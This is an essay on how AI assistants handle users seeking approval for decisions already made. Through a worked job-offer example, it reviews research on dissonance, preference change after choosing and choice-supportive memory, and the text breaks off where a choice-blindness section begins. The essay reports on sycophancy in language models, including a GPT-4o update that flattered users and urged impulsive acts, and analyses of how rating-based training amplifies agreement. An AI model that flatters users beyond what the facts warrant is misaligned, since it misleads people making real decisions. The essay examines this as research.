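# How AI assistants should respond when people seek approval of choices they have already made

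## What is a person asking for when they ask whether they chose well?

People often tell an AI assistant like ChatGPT or Claude about a choice they have already made, such as accepting a job or ending a relationship, and ask to hear that it was right. Psychologists have studied for decades what people think and feel after making a choice, and researchers have more recently begun to study how an assistant's approval affects them. Almost no experiments test what happens when an assistant approves a choice to which someone has already committed. Most of the evidence comes from related settings, such as strangers judging a surgeon's decision or software answering yes or no about a name for a cat.

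Nadia, for example, earns 60,000 a year and has accepted a job in another city that pays 66,000. Her rent will rise by 9,000 a year. She has given the assistant all these figures but has not said whether she compared the rent increase with the raise. She can withdraw until Friday at a cost of 500. She writes, "I did the right thing, didn't I?"

People who want advice about their own lives often ask AI assistants about work. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) classified roughly 6 percent of about 639,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as requests for personal guidance. Of those requests, 26 percent were about careers and 11 percent were about personal finance. The count included people who asked what they should do, so it probably misses many who, like Nadia, asked about something they had already done.

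### Four purposes behind one sentence

Nadia could be asking for any of four things. She may want comfort about a choice she can no longer undo. She may want a check while she still has time to act on the result. She may have no doubts about the job and want encouragement to go through with the move. Or she may mean "right" in the moral sense, because she is leaving behind a partner or parent who counted on her and wants clearance for having hurt them, which depends little on pay or rent.

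| Purpose | Wording that would point to it | Facts that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort about a closed choice | "I keep going over it and I can't change it now" | Friday has passed |
| A check while the choice is open | "Is there anything I've missed?" | She can still withdraw, and a large cost remains uncompared |
| Encouragement to carry it out | "I start on the third and I'm dreading the move" | She has a date and a list of tasks, and raises no new doubt |
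| Clearance for having hurt someone | "Mum cried when I told her" | Another person bears part of the cost |

Real messages seldom show so clearly what the person wants. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the words the same people used when seeking advice and when venting. "Advice" and "should" were more common in requests for advice, while "hate" and "tired" were more common in venting. The differences were large (about 1.6 standard deviations for "should"). Nadia's sentence contains none of the thirty words that best distinguished the two kinds of message.

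Nadia's question contains the tag "didn't I?". On the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, a speaker who adds such a tag implies that she already holds the view and wants the listener to confirm it. The tag therefore shows that Nadia hopes for a yes, but not why, since people seeking comfort and people seeking clearance both hope for that answer.

Assistants do react to this kind of wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 language models, the programs that assistants run on, yes-or-no questions about 20 everyday decisions, such as which job offer to take and whether to relocate. When asked neutrally whether an option was the better choice, the models said yes 48 percent of the time on average. Adding "right?" lowered that to 41 percent, and adding "maybe?" raised it to 68. The sentence "I've settled on it", with no tag, raised agreement by 24 points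 over the neutral question. The merits of the options cannot explain these shifts, because Parikh asked about both options in every pair. The models also don't seem to have been sparing people who had finished deciding, since 15 of 17 models that resisted the "right?" tag agreed with "I'm leaning toward it" at least as often as with the neutral question. The test has limits for a case like Nadia's, because every prompt began "I'm deciding" and a model forced to choose may have answered no when it would otherwise have declined to judge. Still, agreement that varies this much with phrasing is poor evidence that a model has worked out what the person needs.

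### Open and closed choices

The facts of a case are usually a better guide to what a person is asking for than their phrasing, and the most important fact is whether the choice is still open, meaning the person can reverse it without losing too much, or closed. Nadia's choice is open until Friday. She can leave for 500, and every year she stays, the extra rent exceeds her raise.

Whether a cost is "acceptable" depends on the stakes. A fee of 500 is small for getting out of a job that may last years, but far too much for returning a lamp. The fee can also be less than the full cost. If Nadia had already resigned from her old job and been replaced, withdrawing from the new one would leave her without an income, and the same message would be about a closed choice. Even then, it would be useful to check the parts of the decision that were still open, such as whether she could find a cheaper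 flat or ask her new employer for help with moving costs.

Her purpose is harder to establish than her deadline, partly because people expect different things from different listeners. For *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 messages that seek reassurance without asking for it outright. Crowdworkers who read them as messages to another person judged 94 percent of the time that the asker mainly wanted reassurance or sympathy. Crowdworkers who imagined sending them to an AI system expected that kind of support 58 percent of the time, and otherwise expected information. The study also used 50 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, which is close to what this section calls clearance. For those posts, the shares were 68 percent with a human listener and 54 percent with an AI system.

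Some of that gap may come from the design, because one group said what the asker was seeking and the other said what support they would expect, and people do not always want what they expect. But the figures for AI are near the middle, so an assistant that treated every such message as a plea for reassurance would be wrong more than four times in ten. Language models tend to read messages this way. When Cheng and colleagues had them rate, from 0 to 1, how far each writer was seeking validation, the average ratings were above 0.72.

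With odds like these, a single clarifying question can be worthwhile, even though it delays the answer and may feel cold to someone who wanted a kind word. It helps when two purposes are both likely, call for different replies, and can't be told apart from the conversation. Asking Nadia "Are you still weighing whether to go, or is it settled and you're nervous about the move?" would show whether she wants a check or encouragement. If she had written that Friday had passed and she felt sick about it, the question would be unnecessary.

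An assistant that asks Nadia about her purpose should still tell her what she needs to know whatever her answer. She has until Friday to weigh the rent against the raise, and she may not return to the conversation before then. These arguments rest on how the case is set up. The crowdworkers' answers support only the premise that purpose is hard to guess.

### Endorsement and acknowledgement

Endorsement and acknowledgement are easy to confuse. Endorsement means saying that the choice was good or right, as in "You made the right call." Acknowledgement means saying that a feeling or a reason is understandable, without judging the choice, as in "It makes sense to feel unsettled after a decision this size, and I can see why the higher salary appealed to you." If Nadia heard the second reply, then compared her rent with her raise and withdrew, everything in that reply would still be true.

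Some designers of support systems already make this distinction. Under the definition of emotional validation in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), the supporter should treat feelings as understandable "without endorsing inaccurate beliefs or judging the Seeker's choices". Elsewhere, "validation" has a broader meaning. The instructions for emotional support in *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) list "affirmation/validation" beside empathy and encouragement, and a supporter could follow them by comforting Nadia or by telling her she was right. This ambiguity also affects measurement. One of the scales that Cheng and colleagues use counts emotional validation of a person's perspective as a form of excessive agreement, so a reply that offers only acknowledgement could score badly on it.

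Sympathy and endorsement can be hard to separate in practice. "Of course you took it, anyone would have" sounds like sympathy, but it also endorses the choice. An assistant often doesn't know enough to endorse a choice, especially when the person wants to be cleared of wrongdoing, because the one who was hurt is not in the conversation. Anthropic warns against confident verdicts on incomplete or one-sided accounts. One of its examples is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

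### A good decision can turn out badly

An assistant that intends to give a verdict has to decide whether it is judging the decision or the outcome. The quality of a decision depends on how well the person used what they knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time, while the outcome also depends on luck.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a case that separates the quality of a decision from its outcome. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. If a hundred such decisions were made for the same reasons, about eight of the patients would die from the operation.

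Twenty students rated the thinking behind this decision, and others like it, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs in the experiment, ratings averaged 0.70 of a point higher when the decision succeeded. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they too gave higher ratings to decisions that succeeded.

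Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version. The gap was larger, with ratings of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, and it held whether the physician or the patient had made the decision. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they also rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Every participant knew the outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

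People also judge a choice partly by how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could take either $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the sure $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, Nadia may look wise if her old employer goes bankrupt next year, even though she didn't suspect it would when she signed.

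A bad result is a reason to suspect that the decider reasoned badly if the person judging does not know what the decider knew. An assistant with only Nadia's account is often in that position. Baron and Hershey gave their participants every relevant fact, so the outcome told them nothing more about the quality of the decision. They did not test how people judge their own decisions, although they thought a similar effect likely, so applying the finding to Nadia's view of herself is an inference.

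The distinction affects what an assistant could truthfully tell her. If the new firm collapses in the spring for reasons nobody could foresee, she may still have chosen well. But she knew the rent before she accepted, so failing to compare it with the raise would be a flaw in the decision even if she ended up loving the job.

### Why an assistant may lean toward yes

Developers build an assistant in stages, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The company starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it further on examples of good replies. Next, the model writes many replies of its own, the training system scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Part of the score can come from people, who compare replies or press a thumbs-up button. If people tend to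 favour replies that approve of them, training makes such replies more likely. The result is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of users more than the facts warrant.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive acts. The users who tried it before release had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

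*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training. The training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours higher scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the probability of agreement from 50 percent to about 73 percent when β is 1, and to about 88 percent when β is 2. If corrections scored higher, the same training would make agreement less likely.

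Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available scoring models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the AI's reply. The models rated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring reply from larger batches produced more agreement, and on the rest it produced less. Training on ratings therefore does not always produce flattery. Anthropic's automatic grader found sycophancy in only 9 percent of Claude's guidance conversations.

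Unlike those questions, whether Nadia chose well has no known answer, so a rater has less to weigh against the pleasantness of a yes. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without having tested it, that the tilt is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens with a thumbs-up button. Nadia could press it seconds after reading that she did the right thing, months before she learns what she has lost through the move.

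## What does choosing do to a person's opinion of the options?

When Nadia asks whether she was right to take the new job, she may already think better of it than she did before she accepted, even if she has learned nothing new about it. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1950s. It matters to an assistant because satisfaction that comes from having chosen is little evidence of whether the choice was good. In the main experiments, people chose between small things such as art prints, kitchen appliances or snacks, without an assistant, so applying the results to a job is an inference.

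### Festinger's theory

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the explanation that most later work starts from. He argued that a person who knows two things that don't fit together feels pressure to make them fit. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962), he compared this pressure to hunger. Almost every choice creates some of it, because the rejected option had good points and the chosen one has bad points. For Nadia, the higher rent and the friends she is leaving behind both clash with knowing that she has accepted the job. This discomfort is called post-decisional dissonance.

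According to dissonance theory, dissonance grows with the importance of the decision and with the appeal of the rejected option relative to the chosen one. It shrinks when the options have a lot in common. Choosing between two identical cars creates almost no dissonance, because the rejected car has nothing that the chosen one lacks. A choice between similar options can therefore be difficult but create little dissonance.

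A person can reduce dissonance by changing her opinion of the options. Nadia might decide that her old city was dull, or that the higher salary matters more than she had thought. This is rationalization, which means adjusting beliefs or reasons after a choice so that they support it. She could also come to see both jobs as routes to the same career, tell herself that she never really had a choice, or withdraw. Or she could look for information that favours the new job, or get other people to agree that she was right. Asking for approval can be a way to get that agreement, although people also ask for other reasons.

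Festinger believed that opinions begin to shift only once the decision is made and its outcome is clear. His evidence was an experiment by Jon Jecker at Stanford University. High-school girls rated 12 hit records, chose between two they had rated moderately attractive, and then rated all the records again. Before choosing, each girl was told she had a slight chance of getting both. Girls who received only the record they chose rated the two further apart than before. Ratings barely changed among girls who received both, or among those who rated the records again before finding out what they would get.

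If jobs work the same way, Nadia's opinion may shift less while she can still withdraw than it will after Friday. But not knowing what one will receive is different from being able to reverse a choice, so Jecker's result is only weak evidence about choices that can still be reversed.

### Brehm's experiment with eight products

Jack Brehm, whom Festinger advised, ran the experiment that later researchers copied most often. For *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956), he recruited 225 female students at the University of Minnesota for what he described as consumer research. Each student rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable). As payment, she could choose one of two products. The experimenter boxed up her choice and put it with her belongings. Later, with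 the products out of sight, she rated all eight again.

Brehm varied how much dissonance the choice was meant to create. Some students chose between products they had rated about one point apart, and others between products about two and a half points apart. Before the second rating, every student read four short reports, each giving good and bad points of one product. For about half the students in each group, the reports covered the two products in the choice.

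The measure, now called the spreading of alternatives, adds the rise in the chosen product's rating to the fall in the rejected one's. Ratings drift when people repeat them, so Brehm used products outside the choice to estimate the expected change and subtracted it. The table gives the average remaining spread in points on the eight-point scale.

| Products in the choice | Reports covered other products | Reports covered the two products |
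|---|---|---|
| Close in first rating | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Further apart in first rating | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Every figure except 0.11 differed reliably from zero. The spread was larger for close pairs, as the theory predicts, but that difference was statistically reliable only among students who had read about the two products. Owning a product did not explain the rise, because another 30 students received a product as a gift without choosing it, and their opinion of it changed by 0.00 after the same correction.

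Brehm also tested whether new information, at least some of it favourable to the choice, would help people reduce dissonance. He expected students who read about the two products to show more spread than students who read about other products. They showed slightly less, although the difference could have been due to chance. Each report listed two or three merits and two or three faults, so the result suggests that a balanced account of the options need not encourage rationalization, but it doesn't show what a wholly approving message would do.

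Thirty students were accidentally given a choice between similar products, such as the toaster and the sandwich grill. Among the 11 whose two products also had close ratings, 3 (27 percent) changed their ratings in the predicted direction, compared with 59 percent of students who chose between dissimilar products with equally close ratings. The numbers are too small to rely on, but they fit the idea that people rationalize less when they have given up little.

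### How ratings can spread when no preference has changed

For half a century, researchers took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that ratings could spread even if nobody's preferences changed, because a choice also reveals what a person already preferred.

Suppose a woman's true liking for two mugs is 5.4 and 4.6 on a ten-point scale, and that it never changes. Her ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, but on average they match her true liking. The first time, she happens to rate both mugs 5, so an experimenter treats them as tied and asks her to choose. She takes the one she really prefers. When she rates the mugs again, her ratings will on average be 5.4 and 4.6. The chosen mug seems to have gained 0.4 and the rejected one to have lost 0.4, so the experimenter records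 a spread of 0.8 even though she likes each mug as much as she did before.

The result does not require her to choose perfectly. If she picks the better mug with probability p, the spread averages 0.8 when she does and −0.8 when she doesn't:

average spread = 0.8p − 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8(2p − 1)

At p = 0.75 the false spread is 0.4. It disappears only at p = 0.5, when her choice is random and gives no information.

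Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated experiments in which every preference stayed fixed. Ratings of chosen items still rose and ratings of rejected items still fell, and the changes were larger after hard choices, between items with similar first ratings, than after easy ones. When the first ratings are far apart, the choice usually confirms what they already showed, so it adds little information. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern for a different reason, so finding it does not show that choosing changed people's preferences.

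The gift group did not protect Brehm's result either. He left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. Chen and Risen argue that these students' second ratings would tend to move in the opposite direction from those of the students he kept. The gift group still included students like them, because nobody had asked its members to choose. Brehm checked the 48 students' data and concluded that leaving them out could not explain his main findings, but the same artifact affects their ratings.

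Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that spreading must appear when ratings are imperfect and preferences guide choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. Neither the mug example nor the simulations depend on the general theorem. The problem is still real, at least for items that people first rate about equally, which most of these experiments use.

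### What remains after the correction

To measure the artifact, Chen and Risen changed the order of the steps. Everyone ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. One group made this choice after the first ranking and before the second, and the control group made it after both. Choosing could not have influenced the control group's second ranking, so any spread there had to come from what the choice revealed. In the mug example, both groups would show a spread of 0.8, so the difference between them would be zero.

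Among 80 students, the spread was 2.20 places for those who chose between the rankings and 1.75 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the old method, the researchers would have compared 2.20 with zero and concluded that the effect was strong. But these students made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, so they may have felt little dissonance. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second experiment, in which 100 students believed they were sure to get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

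Another solution is to make the choice uninformative. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to read, but the screen had shown nonsense strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer made the choice, ratings did not change.

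Studies with such corrections find a smaller effect than the older ones did. Researchers usually report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Izuma and Murayama combined the first four corrected studies and got a d of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected ones. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found a d of 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. It found no evidence that journals' preference for positive results had produced the effect. Choosing does change what people think of the options, by perhaps two-thirds as much as the uncorrected studies had suggested.

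The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed before they collected data. Participants chose between lotteries and could win real money. In the first stage, each of eight target lotteries appeared beside one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so the experimenters controlled whether people took the target or rejected it. Next, each target appeared beside a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. One target, for instance, had a 32 percent chance of paying £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. The new lottery had a 38 percent chance of paying £3.70 and otherwise paid £1.70.

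If choosing a lottery makes people like it more, those who had chosen the target lotteries should have picked them more often in the second stage than those who had rejected them. Among the 586 people analysed, those who had chosen the targets picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

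The lottery result is consistent with dissonance theory, because people give up nothing by taking a lottery that is better in every respect. But it shows that choosing an option is not always enough to raise a person's opinion of it. A lottery's odds and payoffs are also all on the screen, so opinions of it have less room to change than opinions of a job or a snack. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people made a long series of choices among a limited set of foods, and some pairs came up more than once. The model that best predicted their later choices raised the value of the chosen food and lowered the value of the rejected one after each decision. This evidence comes from people's choices rather than their ratings.

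### Why opinions shift

Researchers disagree about what produces the remaining effect. Festinger proposed that people revise their opinions to relieve discomfort. If he is right, Nadia's new enthusiasm is rationalization, and an assistant can't learn anything about the job from it. The experiments by Brehm and by Chen and Risen fit this explanation, but they measured people's opinions of the items, not how uneasy people felt after choosing.

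A replication across many laboratories failed to find the effect predicted in another classic test of dissonance. In that test, as *When replication fails* (2024) describes it, people write an essay against their own view, and those who feel free to refuse should change their attitudes more than those who feel they have little choice. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* raises the possibility that laboratory settings or changes over time explain the failure. The failure weakens the case for discomfort as a general mechanism, but it concerns essays and does not overturn the results of the 43 corrected studies of choices between options.

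Self-perception theory explains the change in opinion without assuming that people feel discomfort. It holds that people often have only vague preferences, so they infer what they like from what they have done, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes from watching her. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and concludes that she must like it, having forgotten that it was on offer. Nadia might similarly conclude that she must have really wanted the job in another city because she accepted it. The holiday experiment fits this explanation well, since people came to prefer destinations that they mistakenly believed they had picked. The lottery experiment counts against it, at least when people can see everything relevant about the options.

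Spreading may also prepare people to act. Someone who keeps weighing the rejected option will be slower to start on the chosen one, so a firmer opinion could help Nadia pack and go. If so, spreading should be greater when people are intent on carrying out a decision, which psychologists call the implemental mindset. Much of the research on what strengthens or weakens spreading, including work by Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues on this idea, used the uncorrected method. Izuma and Murayama think such findings have a fair chance of holding, because the artifact should affect randomly assigned groups equally, but they want researchers to repeat the studies with proper controls.

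The last explanation is the kindest to the person choosing, because it gives a good reason for the change of opinion. On this account, a hard choice makes people think about things they had skipped, so they refine their opinions while they decide. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, illustrate this with a chocolate bar and an orange. A person first rates both highly because both taste good. When she has to choose, she also considers which is healthier and takes the orange. When she rates them again, she still gives health more weight than she did at first, so she rates the orange higher.

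Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, examined when the change happens. Their 178 participants rated 100 snacks, chose within 50 pairs and then rated the snacks again. Some also rated both snacks in a pair side by side while choosing. These ratings were already further apart than the first ones, which would not happen if the ratings began to separate only after a decision. Larger increases in the gap went with faster and more confident choices. Part of the increase had faded by the final ratings. Seeing two snacks together may itself prompt people to rate them further apart, so the ratings taken during the choice could overstate how much people refine their ratings when they simply think.

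Lee and Pezzulo also cite an analysis of several earlier experiments in which second ratings carried more information about people's choices than first ratings did. If spreading were only noise, the order of the ratings would make no difference. The result therefore rules out noise as the sole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish refinement from rationalization, since both would bring later ratings into line with the choice.

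These explanations are compatible. Refinement cannot explain the holiday experiment, where people had nothing to think about, and relief from discomfort after deciding cannot explain ratings that spread apart beforehand. A person's higher opinion of a chosen option therefore probably comes partly from what she worked out while choosing and partly from a bias created by having chosen. Nadia could not easily tell the two apart, and an assistant that knows only that she is pleased has even less evidence.

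### Looking for agreement

People also tend to prefer information that supports what they already think or have done. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants in total. In a typical study, participants make a decision or state a view, then pick articles to read from a list of titles, half supporting their position and half opposing it. In one study, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract before choosing what to read about it.

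The average preference for supporting information was a d of 0.36. When people had to choose one side or the other, Hart and colleagues calculated d by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.81, so a d of 0.36 corresponds to odds of e^(0.36 × 1.81), or about 1.9 to 1. Someone offered one supporting and one opposing article would choose the supporting one about 66 percent of the time. Albarracín similarly said in a University of Illinois News Bureau release that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

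The preference was stronger among people who held their position with conviction but had little confidence in it, which may describe many people who ask whether they did the right thing. It reversed when opposing information was useful for people's goals. In some studies, for example, participants expected to debate the issue and needed to know the other side's arguments. Nadia's situation is similar if she is looking for a flat, because she needs the figures that count against her choice to make a budget.

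Hart and colleagues also found that people who had just received some support had a weaker preference for supporting information. In some of the studies, that support was a message saying their decision had been smart. An approving reply might therefore make a person more willing to read opposing information. But these studies recorded what people chose to read, so they don't show whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

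Many of the 91 studies concerned opinions on subjects such as politics or religion, so the average is not specific to decisions. The search for studies also ended in February 2008, long before people could ask an assistant. Nadia writes one message instead of picking from a list of titles marked for and against. Her wording can influence which side she hears, so she may get a one-sided answer without looking for one. The models in Parikh's test, for example, agreed more often with users who said they had settled on an option.

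### The size of the shift and what it means for a request for approval

An effect of 0.40 is modest. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the spread had a standard deviation of about 2.6 places, so 0.40 corresponds to roughly one place in a ranking of 15 prints, counting both the chosen print's rise and the rejected print's fall. Individuals also vary a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who has just chosen will show more spread than a random person from the control group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if choosing had no effect.

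The shift could be larger for a job than for a print. Dissonance theory predicts more discomfort after important decisions, and Nadia has given up things that the new job cannot replace. But the shift could also be smaller, because she can still withdraw, and the girls in Jecker's study did not change their ratings until they knew what they would get.

If her opinion has shifted about as much as people's opinions of prints do, the shift could make a close call feel settled. It is less likely to keep her from noticing that her rent is going up by 3,000 a year more than her pay, provided she looks at the two figures together. An assistant that shows her both does not have an overwhelming bias to overcome. It also should not assume that a person who asks for approval has already talked herself into the choice, since many people's opinions barely move and some people still have their original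 doubts.

Being pleased with a choice is still poor evidence that it was a good one, because part of the pleasure may come from having chosen. An assistant that says "you sound happy with this, so it was the right call" would be using an effect of the decision as evidence for it. What Nadia knew and compared before she accepted is better evidence, to the extent that she can recall it accurately.

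## How reliable is a person's memory of why they chose?

An assistant usually learns about a choice only from the person who made it. Even if Nadia is completely candid, she is describing her options from memory, and knowing which one she took can change what she remembers. Psychologists call this choice-supportive memory: remembering the chosen option as better, or the rejected one as worse, than it was. It goes further than the spreading of alternatives because people misremember facts as well as change their opinions. The experiments mostly used imaginary choices, and none involved an AI assistant, so applying their findings to Nadia is an inference.

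### How good points move to the chosen option

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates. Each roommate had five good points and five bad ones. One was good at resolving conflicts but became very depressed over a less than perfect grade. The other was happy to lend out a car but left dirty laundry around the room. After 5 or 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw all 20 points mixed with six new ones and said whether each had belonged to the first roommate, the second or neither.

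The researchers then calculated how far each student's answers favoured one roommate, A, over the other, B:

score = (share of good points given to A + share of bad points given to B) − (share of bad points given to A + share of good points given to B)

A student who attributed 60 percent of the good points and 40 percent of the bad ones to A, and the rest to B, would score (0.6 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. But A might be the more memorable roommate. The researchers therefore calculated how many standard deviations each score was from the average for everyone who saw the same pair, and reversed the sign for students who chose B. If students' choices were unrelated to their memories, the final scores would average zero.

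They averaged 0.22 for both job candidates and blind dates, and 0.35 and 0.44 in two groups that chose a roommate. Another group crossed out the roommate they did not want, and their memories favoured the remaining one by 0.28. All five averages were reliably above zero.

The bias is modest, and most of what the students remembered was right. When they recognised a point about a job candidate, they matched it to the correct candidate 82 percent of the time if it was good and 95 percent if it was bad. The bias was stronger for good points (0.45 in the first roommate group) than for bad ones (0.12). If Nadia's memory works the same way, she is more likely to credit the new job with an advantage of the old one than to blame the old job for a drawback of the new one.

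Mather and colleagues explain these mistakes as errors of source monitoring, which is working out where a memory came from. When a person remembers a fact clearly but not its source, she assumes whichever source seems likely. For example, people who hear a Republican say "I'm pro-choice" tend to later attribute the remark to a speaker they know is a Democrat. A person's own choice is a similar clue, since people presumably pick the better option. If Nadia remembers that one employer offered flexible hours but not which, she may assume it was the one she chose.

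People may also pay more attention to the good points of an option they are about to choose. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of the scenarios students also credited their chosen option with good points that appeared in neither description.

Mather and colleagues expected that in real decisions, wanting to have chosen well could strengthen the bias, but richer memories could leave less room for mistakes. Nadia knows her old job from working in it but the new one mainly from an offer and perhaps some interviews, so her memory of the new job may be easier to distort.

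### Believing that one chose is enough

*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews a 2003 experiment in which 94 students either chose one option from each pair of houses, roommates and cars or had the experimenters assign them one. The students' memories favoured the options they had chosen but not the ones they had been assigned, so having an option does not by itself produce the bias.

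In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather (2007) asked 80 students to choose one option from each of five pairs, such as two cars or two apartments. Two days later, 50 of them misremembered at least one choice. In those cases, their memories favoured the option they thought they had chosen over the one they had actually chosen.

This result has two possible explanations. A student who believed she had chosen a car could remember it more favourably because of that belief, or she could remember the other car's faults and conclude that she had rejected it. Henkel and Mather therefore ran a second experiment in which they controlled which option students believed they had chosen. A week after the choices, they gave students a sheet with one option in each pair already circled and said it was the student's own choice. For two of the four pairs they analysed, this was false. Only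 four of the 61 students said they thought they had chosen differently.

The analysis covered the 48 students who expressed no such doubt and gave reasons for every choice, including those they had never made. Their memories favoured the circled option by 0.47 after a true reminder and 0.50 after a false one. Students matched about 60 percent of the points they recognised to the correct option after a true reminder and about 48 percent after a false one. A true reminder therefore helped them match points to options but did not remove the bias. They also rated memories that supported the supposed choice as more vivid, so if Nadia remembers something clearly, that is weak evidence that the memory is accurate.

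### When someone else picks the option

Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, compared people who chose freely with people who were assigned an option. They told some of the second group that the option had been selected at random, and others that it had been selected in their best interest, based on their personality profile. Participants' memories favoured their option if they had chosen it freely or been told it was in their best interest, but not if they had been told it was random. According to Lind and colleagues, the experiment involved 172 adults and choices of restaurants, cinemas, department stores and gum, with a memory test after 30 minutes.

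This result suggests a problem for an assistant that recommended the choice it is now judging. Suppose Nadia had asked which job to take, and the assistant had recommended the new one after learning about her career and tastes. She might later remember the job as better than it was partly because she trusted the recommendation. If she then praised the job, the assistant could mistake the effect of its own advice for evidence that the advice was good. This is an inference, because Benney and Henkel's participants received an option, whereas Nadia could have ignored the recommendation, and none of them received advice from an AI system.

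### Four kinds of distortion

Lind and colleagues divide choice-supportive memory into four types and assess the evidence for each. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Type | How it might appear in Nadia's account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | She credits the new employer with flexible hours that the old one offered | Strong when people see a list of features and say where each belongs |
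| Fact distortion | She remembers the rent increase as 7,000 instead of 9,000 | Few studies, though they found it |
| False memory | She remembers a promise of promotion that nobody made | Indirect, from new features that people thought they had seen |
| Selective forgetting | She forgets that her old job had a short commute | Weak and mixed |

Most of the evidence comes from people sorting a list of features. There is much less research on people producing an account from memory, as Nadia has to. Depping and Freund asked participants to recall what they could without a list and found no choice-supportive bias. The longest delay in the experiments that Lind and colleagues reviewed was two days, so those experiments provide little evidence about decisions made months ago. The review also left out studies that gave people new information after the choice, such as Henkel and Mather's false reminders.

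An assistant therefore has reason to check which job a benefit belongs to, but no reason to assume that Nadia's whole account is unreliable.

### Defending a choice that one did not make

The experiments described so far tested memory of the options. A person can remember both options correctly and still be wrong about why she chose one of them. Research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they were given something other than what they chose, comes closer to testing memory of reasons.

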